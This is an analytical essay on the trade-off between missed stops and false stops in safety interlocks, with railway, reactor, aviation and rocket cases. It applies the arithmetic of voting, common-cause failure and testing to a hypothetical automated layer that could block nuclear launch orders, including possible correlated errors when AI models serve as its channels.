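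Let $\lambda_S$ be the rate at which each channel makes false calls, and $D$ the average time before staff clear one. In a 2oo3 system, any of the three channels can make the first false call, and a false stop occurs if one of the other two also makes a false call before staff clear the first. The rate of false stops is therefore $3\lambda_S \times 2\lambda_S D = 6\lambda_S^2 D$.

The table uses 0.02 a year for both $\lambda$ and $\lambda_S$, so each channel develops each kind of fault about once every 50 years. Its figures are also based on yearly tests and 0.01 years, or just under four days, to clear a false call.

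| Voting | Missed stops per demand | Result | False stops per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | $\lambda T/2$ | 0.01 | $\lambda_S$ | 0.02 |
| 1oo2 | $(\lambda T)^2/3$ | 0.00013 | $2\lambda_S$ | 0.04 |
| 2oo2 | $\lambda T$ | 0.02 | $2\lambda_S^2 D$ | 0.000008 |
| 2oo3 | $(\lambda T)^2$ | 0.0004 | $6\lambda_S^2 D$ | 0.000024 |
| 2oo4 | $(\lambda T)^3$ | 0.000008 | $12\lambda_S^2 D$ | 0.000048 |

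Compared with a single channel, two channels can reduce either missed stops or false ones, but not both. 1oo2 voting, where either channel can trigger a stop, makes missed stops 75 times rarer but doubles the false ones. 2oo2 voting, where both channels must agree, nearly eliminates false stops but doubles the missed ones. A third channel lets designers reduce both. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* states that a MooN system can tolerate N−M dead channels and M−1 false calls. These add up to N−1, so each extra channel lets the system tolerate one more fault of whichever kind the designer chooses.

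The false-stop figures depend heavily on how quickly staff clear a false call. PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, gets the same missed-stop figures but uses a formula in which a false call remains uncleared for about half a year on average. With a false-call rate of 0.01 a year, it finds that 2oo2 voting gives one false stop in about 10,000 years. If staff cleared each call in under four days, Ye's formula would give one in 500,000 years. Engineers have also paid less attention to false stops than to missed ones. Ye notes that the international standard for process plants requires designers to set a maximum rate of false stops but gives no formula for calculating that rate.

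Designers must also choose what to do with a channel that they know is faulty. If a 2oo4 system counts it as a call for a trip, only one of the other three channels needs to call for a trip, so they work as 1oo3. If the system ignores the faulty channel, the other three work as 2oo3. At the rates above, 1oo3 voting would miss about one stop in 500,000 but cause a false stop every 17 years. Westinghouse plants made this choice by hand when they began bypassing channels under test. *Relko Experience with Reliability Analyses of Safety Digital I&C* (Macsadiova, Sopira and Hlavac, 2014) describes a digital reactor protection system whose computers can change the voting automatically when they detect a bad signal.

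### The common-cause floor

The table assumes that channels fail independently. If a share $\beta$ of each channel's dangerous faults disables every channel at once, those faults add the same amount as a single channel with fault rate $\beta\lambda$, however many channels there are:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{shared}} \approx \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}$$

With $\beta$ at 5%, this floor is 0.0005, more than 60 times the ideal 2oo4 figure of 0.000008. The next table applies the same 5% to false calls.

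| Voting | Missed stops per demand | False stops per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 0.00062 | 0.04 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00086 | 0.0010 |
| 2oo4 | 0.00051 | 0.0010 |

Adding a fourth channel to a 2oo3 system makes missed stops 50 times rarer if the channels fail independently, but only about 40% rarer if failures can have shared causes. Voting still makes false stops much rarer, with about one every 1,000 years for 2oo4 compared with one every 25 years for 1oo2.

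Even 5% may be optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and recommended shares of 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. At 15%, the floor in this example would be 0.0015. The installations varied widely, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment, so a designer could not simply use the average.

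False stops need their own estimate of $\beta$, because their shared causes may differ from those of missed stops. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. They also describe false demands, in which working equipment responds to something that resembles a real demand, as when a fire detector reacts to reflected sunlight. Voting does not help if the same reflection triggers every detector. A nuclear layer whose channels all relied on the same satellites would be vulnerable to a false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983.

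If the channels were AI models, the overlap could be much larger. For two channels with error rates $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

$$q_1q_2 + \rho\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models judging whether claims are true. If both channels have the same small error rate $q$, the second term is about $\rho q$, so $\rho$ corresponds to $\beta$. With one method of reading the models' internal states, $\rho$ was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Both values are far above the roughly 3% for the Westinghouse driver cards. Using models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method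 the share rose slightly.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence bears on another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. By a standard statistical measure, the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Kohli's models are now dated, but Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar effect among models current in June 2026. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

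Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why even programs written by separate teams tend to fail together. Some cases are harder than others, so one program's failure suggests that the case is hard and that the other may fail too. A launch order during a confusing attack would probably be hard for every channel.

### A break-even point for a nuclear block

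The numbers in this part are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that a launch order reaches a stop-only layer, and let $p$ be the chance that the order is invalid, either because nobody with authority gave it or because it rests on a false warning. The layer catches a share $c$ of invalid orders and wrongly blocks a share $f$ of valid ones. Let $L_1$ be the loss if an invalid order goes through and $L_2$ the loss if a valid order does not. Compared with having no layer, the expected gain per order is $pcL_1 - (1-p)fL_2$, which is positive when

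$$p > \frac{fL_2}{cL_1 + fL_2}$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, this layer catches nine invalid orders in ten and wrongly blocks one valid order in 100. If the losses are equal, the break-even point is about 1.1%, so the layer would do more harm than good if fewer than one order in 91 were invalid. The layer is 90 times as likely to block an invalid order as a valid one, so if valid orders outnumber invalid ones by more than 90 to 1, a blocked order is still more likely to be valid.

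Catching more invalid orders would barely lower this threshold. Even if the layer caught every one, $p$ would still have to exceed 0.99%, whereas cutting $f$ to one in 1,000 would lower the threshold to 0.11%. Designers of a nuclear block should therefore focus on reducing false stops unless they think invalid orders are fairly common.

The losses matter just as much, and people disagree about them. If a wrongful block is ten times as bad as an invalid launch, the threshold rises to 10%. Someone who thinks retaliation would only kill more people might put $L_2$ near zero, in which case almost any layer is worth having. Views about $p$ differ at least as widely. If Frankel was right that an unauthorized launch was about as likely as an authorized one during the Cold War, $p$ was around one half, and the layer would have been worthwhile unless a wrongful block was more than 90 times as bad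 as an invalid launch.

Voting also changes the threshold. Take two independent channels, each with $c = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$. If either can block an order, the pair catches 99% of invalid orders but wrongly blocks about 2% of valid ones, and the threshold is about 2%. If both must agree to block an order, they catch only 81% of invalid orders but wrongly block one valid order in 10,000, and the threshold falls to 0.012%. With equal losses, requiring agreement gives the larger expected gain when $p$ is below about 10%, and letting either channel block does so above that. But if the channels' errors had a correlation of 0.3, as AI models' errors might, the threshold with agreement would be about 0.37%, some 30 times higher than with independent channels.

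The formula counts only what happens after an order, so it leaves out deterrence. Jon Lindsay, who studies nuclear command systems, says deterrence depends on weapons being usable when needed. Suppose the chance of any launch order is one in 1,000 a year, 10% of orders are invalid, and an enemy attack is as bad as either of the other losses. The layer above would then have a positive expected value, but raising the yearly chance of an attack by eight in 100,000 would cancel it. The layer could also lower the chance of an attack, because an enemy less afraid of a mistaken launch might be less tempted to strike first.

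Better information can reduce both errors. An essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019) attributes both to time pressure and recommends giving the president the option of ordering a delayed response. Extra time could improve both $c$ and $f$, whereas changing the voting rule usually improves one and worsens the other.

### One central block or many separate ones

If a force of 400 missiles had a single central block that wrongly stopped 1% of valid orders, there would be a 1% chance that none of the missiles could launch. If each missile instead had its own independent block with the same error rate, the expected loss would still be four missiles. But with independent blocks, the chance of losing all 400 is one in $10^{800}$, and the chance of losing more than ten is only about 0.3%.

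For invalid orders, the comparison reverses. A central block that catches 90% of them would stop the whole launch nine times in ten. Separate blocks that each catch 90% would let about 40 missiles through on average, and the chance of stopping every missile would be about one in two billion billion. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, each block could miss at most about one invalid order in 3,800.

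Forty missiles would do less damage than 400, but they could still destroy dozens of cities and provoke full retaliation. Separate blocks are therefore better for a state that mainly fears losing its ability to retaliate, and a central block is better for one that mainly fears a mistaken launch. If the order covers only one missile, the two designs perform equally well.

Separate blocks give this protection only if they are independent. If 5% of wrongful blocks came from a cause common to all the missiles, the chance of losing the whole force would be one in 2,000. If all 400 blocks ran the same program on the same warning data, they might share nearly all their errors, and the design would behave like a central block, but with 400 parts to maintain. The W47's separate safing wires had the same weakness.

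Staff can at least check separate blocks by sampling. Sandia Lab News describes a programme that tested 11 weapons of each type a year, which gave a 90% chance of finding, within two years, a defect present in 10% of them. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the same figure for its own sampling. By the same arithmetic, the programme would have only about a 20% chance of finding a defect present in 1% of the weapons. Darby, in *Sample sizes for confidence limits for reliability*, found that one of Sandia's methods gave samples that were too small when the stockpile was small.

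### What tests can show when real demands are rare

Confirming the example values of $f$ and $c$ would not take many tests. If a layer wrongly blocks a share $f$ of valid orders, the chance that it passes $n$ of them in a row is $(1-f)^n$. With $f$ at 1%, this falls below 5% after 299 orders, so a layer that passed 299 valid orders in a row would give testers 95% confidence that $f$ was below 1%. Blocking 29 invalid orders in a row would give the same confidence that $c$ was at least 0.9. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in $n$ tests rules out failure rates above $3/n$ with 95% confidence, and above $4.6/n$ with 99%.

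Stricter targets need far more tests. At 99% confidence, Littlewood puts the requirement at about 4,600 failure-free demands for a failure rate of one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses deliberately pessimistic starting assumptions and gets between 46,861 and 51,882 for one in 10,000. It also cites an earlier result that when a test fails and programmers fix the fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero.

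Real launch orders cannot supply such numbers, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Years of service without a launch order would not help either, because the layer would never have been tested and its record would be consistent with any value of $f$ from zero to 100%.

Simulated orders could easily supply the numbers. Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing one copy of a flight-control program to a failure rate of one in a billion ten-hour flights would take more than a million years. But the same calculation gives only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A nuclear layer would receive inputs far less often than that, so computers could run it through millions of simulated orders.

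The simulated orders are hard to make realistic. Littlewood stresses that tests support a reliability figure only if they resemble real demands, including how often each kind occurs. At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, testers ran enough demands on the reactor protection software to support a failure rate of one in 10,000. But the tests were not statistically representative of real demands, and experts accepted only one in 1,000. Those engineers understood how a reactor overheats, whereas testers estimating $f$ would have to guess how a real nuclear attack would look through damaged sensors and failing communications. They would also need to know the right answer in each case, and people may disagree about whether an ambiguous warning justified an order.

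Running more simulations does not necessarily solve this. If one team writes all the scenarios, the ten-thousandth may test little that the first hundred did not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses what an assessor should conclude when success in one test makes success in the next more likely. If the software certainly has some faults, a long run of successes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence that it meets its target, because the run becomes a sign that the tests are near-copies of one another. This cannot happen if the software might be entirely free of faults. A simple interlock might be fault-free, but a program that judges whether a warning is real almost certainly is not.

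A simpler second channel partly gets round these limits. Sizewell B has about 100,000 lines of protection software and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Littlewood shows that if the software fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any fault, engineers can claim a combined failure rate of one in a million demands. This assumes only that software failures are unrelated to whether the backup is perfect, which is easier to believe than that two imperfect systems fail independently. The argument covers only missed stops, because either channel can still cause a false one. A nuclear layer would also need a backup that is simple enough to prove correct but can still recognise a mistaken order.

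Existing American tests would provide some evidence about $f$. *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. Under the instruction, the armed services estimate the chance that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to carry it out in time, and test flights start with an exercise order where feasible. If a new layer blocked some of those orders because of broken equipment, the tests could detect it. However, the results are secret, and every exercise order is valid by design, so the tests would provide no evidence about $c$. The instruction rates one airborne launch link as fully satisfactory at 99% connectivity and unacceptable below 96%, so planners would probably regard a 1% rate of wrongful blocks as a serious problem.

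Tests of the layer cannot estimate $p$, which depends on leaders, warning systems and enemies. People interpret the most obvious evidence, the record of false alarms, in opposite ways. A Hudson Institute paper quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan on "the catch 22 of close calls", in which a false alarm that ends harmlessly may show that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. An optimist could reasonably put $p$ below the 1.1% threshold, while a pessimist could put it many times higher.

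## What do needless stops cost, and how do people respond to them?

Most needless stops waste only time and money, though a few have injured people or destroyed working machines. The greater harm usually comes later, when people who have experienced many false stops begin to disbelieve the real ones or switch the protection off.

### Reactor trips since 1980

American reactors now trip about one-fifteenth as often as they did in the early 1980s. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, gives a median of 7.3 automatic trips per plant in 1980 and zero by 2000. Eisenhut counted 499 unplanned trips at 77 plants in 1983 (*1983 Reactor Trip Statistics*, 1984). The most recent figures come from NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tracker built on reports to the NRC. The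 sources count slightly different things, but the decline is far too large for those differences to matter.

| Period | Trips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 7.3 automatic trips per plant (median) | Nuclear Energy Institute |
| 1983 | 6.5 unplanned trips per plant (mean) | Eisenhut |
| 1988 | 285 in the whole fleet, about 2.6 per reactor | Nuclear Energy Institute |
| 2019 | 48 in the whole fleet, about 0.5 per reactor | Nuclear Energy Institute |
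| 2021–2025 | 41 a year in the whole fleet, about 0.4 per reactor | NukeWorker |

The decline was interrupted in late 2023 and early 2024, when trips rose after two record-low years, according to a chapter by the industry's own oversight institute in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. In 2026, reactors had tripped only 19 times by 10 November.

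These public counts set an upper limit on needless trips, and the true number is probably well below it. Most unplanned trips follow a real upset, such as the loss of a pump, and operators order many of them by hand (315 of the 779 that NukeWorker has logged since 2011). *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) puts 34 of the 41 events behind the trips of 2022 in the mildest category, which covers false trips but also turbine trips and other upsets that leave the plant's cooling intact.

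Many of the trips in the 1980s began outside the reactor, in the pumps, turbines and electrical equipment that any power station has. The NRC analysed 494 trips from 1984 and traced about half of those caused by human error above 15% power to staff without an operator's licence. *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants* compiled more than 100 remedies. Its design changes mostly made the water supply, the turbine-generator and the electrical systems more reliable, and the rest covered operation, training, testing and maintenance. Plants later looked for single parts whose failure would stop the reactor. A plant can also limit the reactor instead of stopping it, by automatically lowering its power when a water pump fails.

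The industry therefore cut trips mainly by having fewer upsets, without needing to make the protection less sensitive. This also made missed stops rarer. Eide and colleagues estimated that the automatic trip in the analogue Westinghouse design fails 22 times in a million demands. At that rate, a reactor with 6.5 demands a year would have a failed trip about once in 7,000 years, and one with 0.4 demands a year about once in 110,000 years. The same approach in nuclear command would mean fewer false warnings and confusing orders for an automated layer to judge.

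Each trip is still expensive. Over the last five years, reactors took about 11 days on average to return to full power after a trip. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor produced nothing throughout, it would lose 264,000 megawatt-hours, worth around $10 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. A purely false trip should cost much less, because the average includes long repairs.

### Unneeded braking on American railways

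According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), American railways must report how often Positive Train Control fails to start properly before a journey, malfunctions, or cuts out. They must also report how often it braked a train and probably prevented an accident.

Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, estimated for the same agency how often these failures stop trains unnecessarily. They fed the 2020 trouble tickets of four railways into a model of train movements, which produced 182.7 unnecessary stops per million train-miles, or about one every 5,500 miles. The rate ranged from about one every 2,200 miles on the worst railway to about one every 7,900 on the best.

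An older industry goal allowed one false brake application per million train-miles. The newer rate looks much worse, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the newer measure also counts trains whose drivers stopped in response to an incorrect display, for example when a trackside unit had stopped transmitting. The tickets were also of poor quality, and the onboard software was improving quickly during 2020, so today's rate may be lower.

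All the problems together, including crew mistakes, reduced average train speed by only about 0.2%. Crew mistakes caused the most delay, and onboard software caused the most unnecessary stops.

Faulty onboard hardware did more harm to safety, because crews usually cannot repair it on the way and instead finish the journey with the system switched off. Trains ran without active protection for 0.207% of the time, or about one hour in 480. Vieira and colleagues calculated that if the hardware ran 2.5 times as long between failures, unnecessary stops would fall by about 11% and unprotected running by 45%. Unlike most changes to a voting rule, more reliable parts reduce both kinds of error, partly because crews have fewer reasons to switch the system off.

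### Qantas Flight 72 and the first Electron

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The computers pushed the nose down again, less violently, about three minutes later. The pilots diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airfield.

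The command came from flight-envelope protection, the functions that keep an airliner within its safe range of speeds and angles. If the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, it stalls, so the computers lower the nose. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the false reading to one of three units that measure this angle, among other things. The unit had begun to send brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes, labelled as valid.

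To guard against this, the computers compared all three readings and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, they could use the bad value. Two of the units worked correctly throughout, so the aircraft had enough good data to avoid the accident. The flaw was in the rule for combining the readings, and none of the manufacturer's reviews, tests or simulations had found it.

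The Australian Transport Safety Bureau knew of no other such dive in over 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. The flaw was rare enough to satisfy the certification rules, which class an event like this as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", but Airbus still redesigned the calculation. It also gave crews a procedure for handling the faulty unit, because pulling back on the stick does not cancel this protection. Pilots have to switch off equipment that feeds it, and they cannot diagnose the fault and do that in two seconds.

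In May 2017 a needless stop ended the first flight of Electron, a small rocket built by Rocket Lab. Four minutes after lift-off from New Zealand, at an altitude of 224 km, a contractor's ground equipment briefly lost contact with the rocket. SpaceNews reports that the contractor had set up the equipment wrongly, and that data from Rocket Lab's own receiving equipment confirmed the rocket was on its planned path.

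Range safety officials, who protect the public from stray rockets, ordered the termination under a standard procedure for the loss of data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017), the system on board the rocket ends a flight by shutting down the engines. It did not blow the rocket up. The NZ Herald reports that the rocket broke up as it fell back into the atmosphere.

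Involving people in the decision did not help here, because the procedure specified what to do when the data stopped, and they had no time to investigate. The rule is sensible on a rocket range, where losing a test flight is much better than letting a rocket head for a town.

### When people stop believing the alarm

If a layer has often been wrong, doubting it can be quite rational. Using the symbols from the break-even calculation, where $p$ is the share of orders that are invalid, $c$ the share of those the layer catches, and $f$ the share of valid orders it wrongly blocks, the chance that any given block is correct is

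$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

With $c = 0.9$, $f = 0.01$ and one order in 1,000 invalid, about 8% of blocks would be correct. About 11 in 12 would stop valid orders, even though the layer lets 99% of valid orders through.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people adjust to how often alarms are false. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, depending on the group. About nine in ten volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. This is a poor strategy if they cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who answers a quarter of the alarms at random will, on average, miss three-quarters of the real emergencies.

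In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared two kinds of faulty monitor, one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. False alarms made people slower to act on an alarm and also less willing to trust the monitor when it was silent. Misses seemed to affect only the second kind of trust. (Too much trust in a silent monitor is a separate danger.)

The effect is not inevitable. In 2009, Wickens and other colleagues examined real collision alerts at American air traffic control centres. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but the study found no sign that controllers had begun to ignore them. One likely reason is that controllers can check the radar themselves. A missile crew facing a blocked order would have much less information for judging whether the block was right.

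A stop is harder to ignore than an alarm, so people who think it was needless undo it. British railway staff call this "reset and continue". The driver at Chalfont & Latimer did it in both 2007 and 2020. The 60-second TPWS brake hold did not prevent the 2007 case, because a driver who is wrong about why the train stopped can still be wrong after waiting a minute.

The original TPWS cab equipment made this mistake easier because the same light flashed whether the train had passed a red signal or the driver had only been slow to acknowledge a warning. Newer equipment has separate lights and a spoken instruction to contact the signaller. This seems a better remedy than a longer delay, since it corrects the belief that leads the driver to restart.

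### Southall

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train from Swansea to London ran past two caution signals and a red one at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The train carried two systems that could have prevented the collision, and neither was working.

The first was the Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn in the cab before a caution or red signal and brakes the train if the driver does not respond. Another driver had isolated it earlier that day after it developed a fault. A faulty set can hold the brakes on, so isolating it may be the only way to get a train moving. The rules at the time allowed the train to stay in service at full speed. Staff could have turned the train round so that the power car with working equipment led, but they did not.

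The second system, a trial version of automatic train protection, would have supervised the train's speed continuously, but it was switched off. The operator had not kept enough drivers trained to use it, and the system had been unreliable in the past.

A public inquiry led by the engineer and lawyer John Uff blamed the driver's inattention, but also the failure to keep the protection working. Each decision was understandable by itself, because isolating the warning system avoided cancelling a train, and leaving the other system off avoided delays and training costs. But with both systems off, the express train depended on the driver's attention alone.

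Stricter rules did not end the practice. Seven months after the Wootton Bassett incident in 2015, staff of the same company switched off TPWS on another steam train, near Doncaster. The regulator banned the company's steam services until it improved.

### Managing a bypass

No industry has managed to do without bypasses, because equipment needs testing, sensors break, and trains sometimes have to pass a failed signal. So engineers try to make each bypass brief, visible and somewhat inconvenient.

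The shortest overrides end automatically. When a signaller authorises a driver to pass a red signal, the driver presses a TPWS override button, which suppresses the stop for about 20 seconds on a passenger train and 60 seconds on a freight train. At many Westinghouse reactors, the licence lets staff bypass a channel for up to 12 hours to test it, but this limit is weaker than a timer because it depends on people obeying it.

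Requiring a second person's approval guards against one person's mistake. In the procedure that Vieira and colleagues modelled, a crew whose Positive Train Control has failed must stop, get the dispatcher's authorisation to disable it, and continue at reduced speed. The dispatcher can see where other trains are, which gives the decision information the crew lacks. The lower speed makes a collision less severe and gives the railway a reason to repair the equipment. Under the international standard for process plants, a plant may likewise keep running with a safety function bypassed only if other measures make up for the lost protection.

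A reactor's voting rules can create the same incentive. Meyer (1988), in *Nuclear Plant Aging Research on Reactor Protection Systems*, describes a plant where staff switch from two-out-of-four to one-out-of-three voting after a fault in one channel. A false trip signal from any one of the three remaining channels will then shut the reactor down, so the owner has good reason to repair the faulty channel quickly.

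Logging works more slowly. The quarterly reports to the Federal Railroad Administration separate faults on the train, on the track, in communications and in the back office, so a railway can find the part that leads crews to cut the system out. But a log protects people only if someone with the power to act reads it. The Washington Metro's computers, for example, recorded signs of the Fort Totten fault, but among thousands of other alarms.

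### Drills, alerts and the last word

Real launch orders are so rare that crews would learn about a nuclear layer almost entirely from drills, tests and alerts. Suppose that a force handles 500 exercise orders a year, the layer wrongly blocks 1% of them, and one invalid order arrives in a century. Over that century, the layer would make about 500 false blocks and probably one correct block. For at least half the blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block no more than about one valid order in 55,000.

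A layer with the 1% rate would probably be loosened or bypassed before the crisis it was meant for. Commanders would ask for this after the first dozen spoiled exercises, and they would have a strong case, because each false block would suggest that the deterrent might fail. F-16 designers accepted late interventions for much the same reason, and the dispute over the Minuteman's row of zeros is about whether a safeguard was weakened for the sake of readiness. Military discipline might slow this process, but it could also hide it, because there is no outside regulator to find a secret bypass.

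Exempting drills from the layer would prevent the annoyance. But crews would then experience their first block during a real emergency, and drills would no longer provide evidence about how often the layer wrongly blocks an order.

Removing the bypass creates a worse problem, because if nobody can lift a block, the machine has final control over whether a state can retaliate. Only people could still start a launch, as asymmetric automation is meant to ensure, but they could do so only if the layer did not block it. Qantas 72 shows that a well-tested protective function can be wrong in a way its designers never considered, and that the people on board can know something is wrong but be unable to correct it in time.

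That leaves a bypass that is hard to use but possible, and the civilian methods for controlling one only partly fit. A timer that restores the block after each use would work well in peacetime. Requiring a second person's approval is more difficult, because an attack might kill that person or cut off communication with them, so several people in different places would need the power to approve. They would also need evidence independent of the first officer's. The Electron officials acted on a single data link while other equipment was receiving good data. A second officer looking at the same false warning as the first would have little reason to refuse.

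## Is stopping always safe, even when an adversary causes it?

Stopping is not always safe. A reactor still needs cooling after its chain reaction ends, and a burning train may be in more danger stopped in a tunnel than moving through it. An adversary can also trigger a stop. On a railway this usually delays trains by minutes, but a forged order blocking nuclear use could leave a state unable to respond to an attack.

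### The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine began an emergency shutdown during a turbine test. Within seconds, a sharp rise in power destroyed the reactor. Soviet experts at first put almost all the blame on the operators. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), a revised account that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1992, still criticises the operators but gives much more weight to the reactor's design, including its control rods.

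Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so designers used it to keep water out of the space that a withdrawn rod left behind. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water beneath it. The bottom of the core then absorbed fewer neutrons, and the chain reaction there sped up. A rod took 18 seconds to travel about 7 metres, so at that average speed the graphite needed about three seconds to push out the water.

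The size of this effect depended on the reactor's state, which was unusually bad that night. The operators had withdrawn almost all the rods, and the top and bottom of the core were behaving almost like separate reactors. Power also tended to rise as the cooling water turned to steam, and the extra power boiled more water. The IAEA calls the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, and a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have set off much the same accident.

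Before the test, the operators had bypassed an automatic trip that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped, as their procedures required. The IAEA's first report, in 1986, held that the trip would have saved the reactor. The revised report finds that the trip might well have destroyed it slightly sooner, because it would have inserted the same control rods into the same core.

Engineers had discovered the flaw in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The Chernobyl reactor would have been much safer with its rods fully inserted, but it had to pass through a more dangerous state to get there. In runtime assurance terms, it had left the region from which its backup could recover it.

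A nuclear-command layer could have a similar problem if a block took effect partway through a launch. Suppose the launch order was a mistake and 10 of 400 missiles had already left. Those 10 would do far less damage than all 400, but they could easily start a nuclear war, and the other 390 would then be targets in their silos. A block is therefore much safer before the first missile leaves than after.

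### Heat after a successful trip

A successful trip ends the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay and give off heat. If a reactor has run at power $P_0$ for $T$ seconds, a common approximation for its power $t$ seconds after the trip is

$$\frac{P}{P_0} \approx 0.062\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

A reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year still produces about 180 megawatts one second after shutdown, 30 after an hour, 13 after a day and 7 after a week. The heat after a day is still enough to boil away about 500 tonnes of water every 24 hours.

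On 11 March 2011, an earthquake tripped the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. *Accident Review*, by the plant's owner, TEPCO, reports that all the control rods went in, the emergency generators started, and the emergency systems kept cooling the reactors. Then a tsunami flooded the generators and the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling. According to the IAEA, the site lost every power source except one emergency generator and could no longer cool the reactors. The fuel in all three melted. TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* attributes the accident to the failure to cool the reactors.

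The trip system worked at Fukushima, but safety then depended on other equipment working within a limited time. Similarly, if a launch were blocked, the state's sensors, communications and weapons would have to survive, possibly under attack, while people worked out whether the order was valid. Otherwise, lifting the block later would achieve nothing.

### Fires in tunnels

A train is normally safe when it is standing still. But on 11 November 2000, a faulty heater set fire to a funicular train carrying skiers up a mountain at Kaprun in Austria. As a fail-safe, the train was designed to stop if it lost hydraulic pressure. The fire breached a hydraulic line, and the train stopped inside a steep tunnel. The tunnel drew the smoke upwards like a chimney, and 155 people died. The 12 passengers who escaped from the train went downhill, past the fire.

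Because of this danger, European rules now require passenger trains that use the longest tunnels to be able to keep running for 15 minutes with a fire on board, long enough to cover 20 km at 80 km/h. Drivers can also override a passenger's emergency brake so that the train does not stop somewhere dangerous.

Moving on is not always best either. The Channel Tunnel's operator originally told drivers to take a burning lorry shuttle out of the tunnel. On 18 November 1996, a driver with a fire on board stopped because a warning light indicated that the train might derail. All 34 people on board escaped alive through the service tunnel alongside. The operator then changed its rule so that drivers stop beside a door to the service tunnel, which is safer because passengers can escape through it.

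At Kaprun the fail-safe brake responded to the loss of pressure without any information about the fire or the tunnel. A nuclear layer that checked only whether a warning met certain criteria would similarly lack information about the wider situation. Blocking nuclear use could be harmless on a quiet day but disastrous ten minutes before an attack landed.

### Nine reactors in about a minute

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and nine American reactors tripped within about 60 seconds. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces all nine trips to the grid disturbance, although different protective devices responded to it. At Indian Point, north of New York City, the grid's frequency fell far enough to trip coolant pumps, and the low water flow then tripped two reactors. At two reactors in northern New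 York, the turbine controls worked so hard correcting for frequency changes that their oil pressure fell, which tripped the reactors.

If each of the 100 American reactors then running had tripped once a year at random, two would have tripped within the same minute about once in 50 years, and nine practically never. The shared cause was outside the plants, so extra channels or more reliable breakers inside them would have made no difference.

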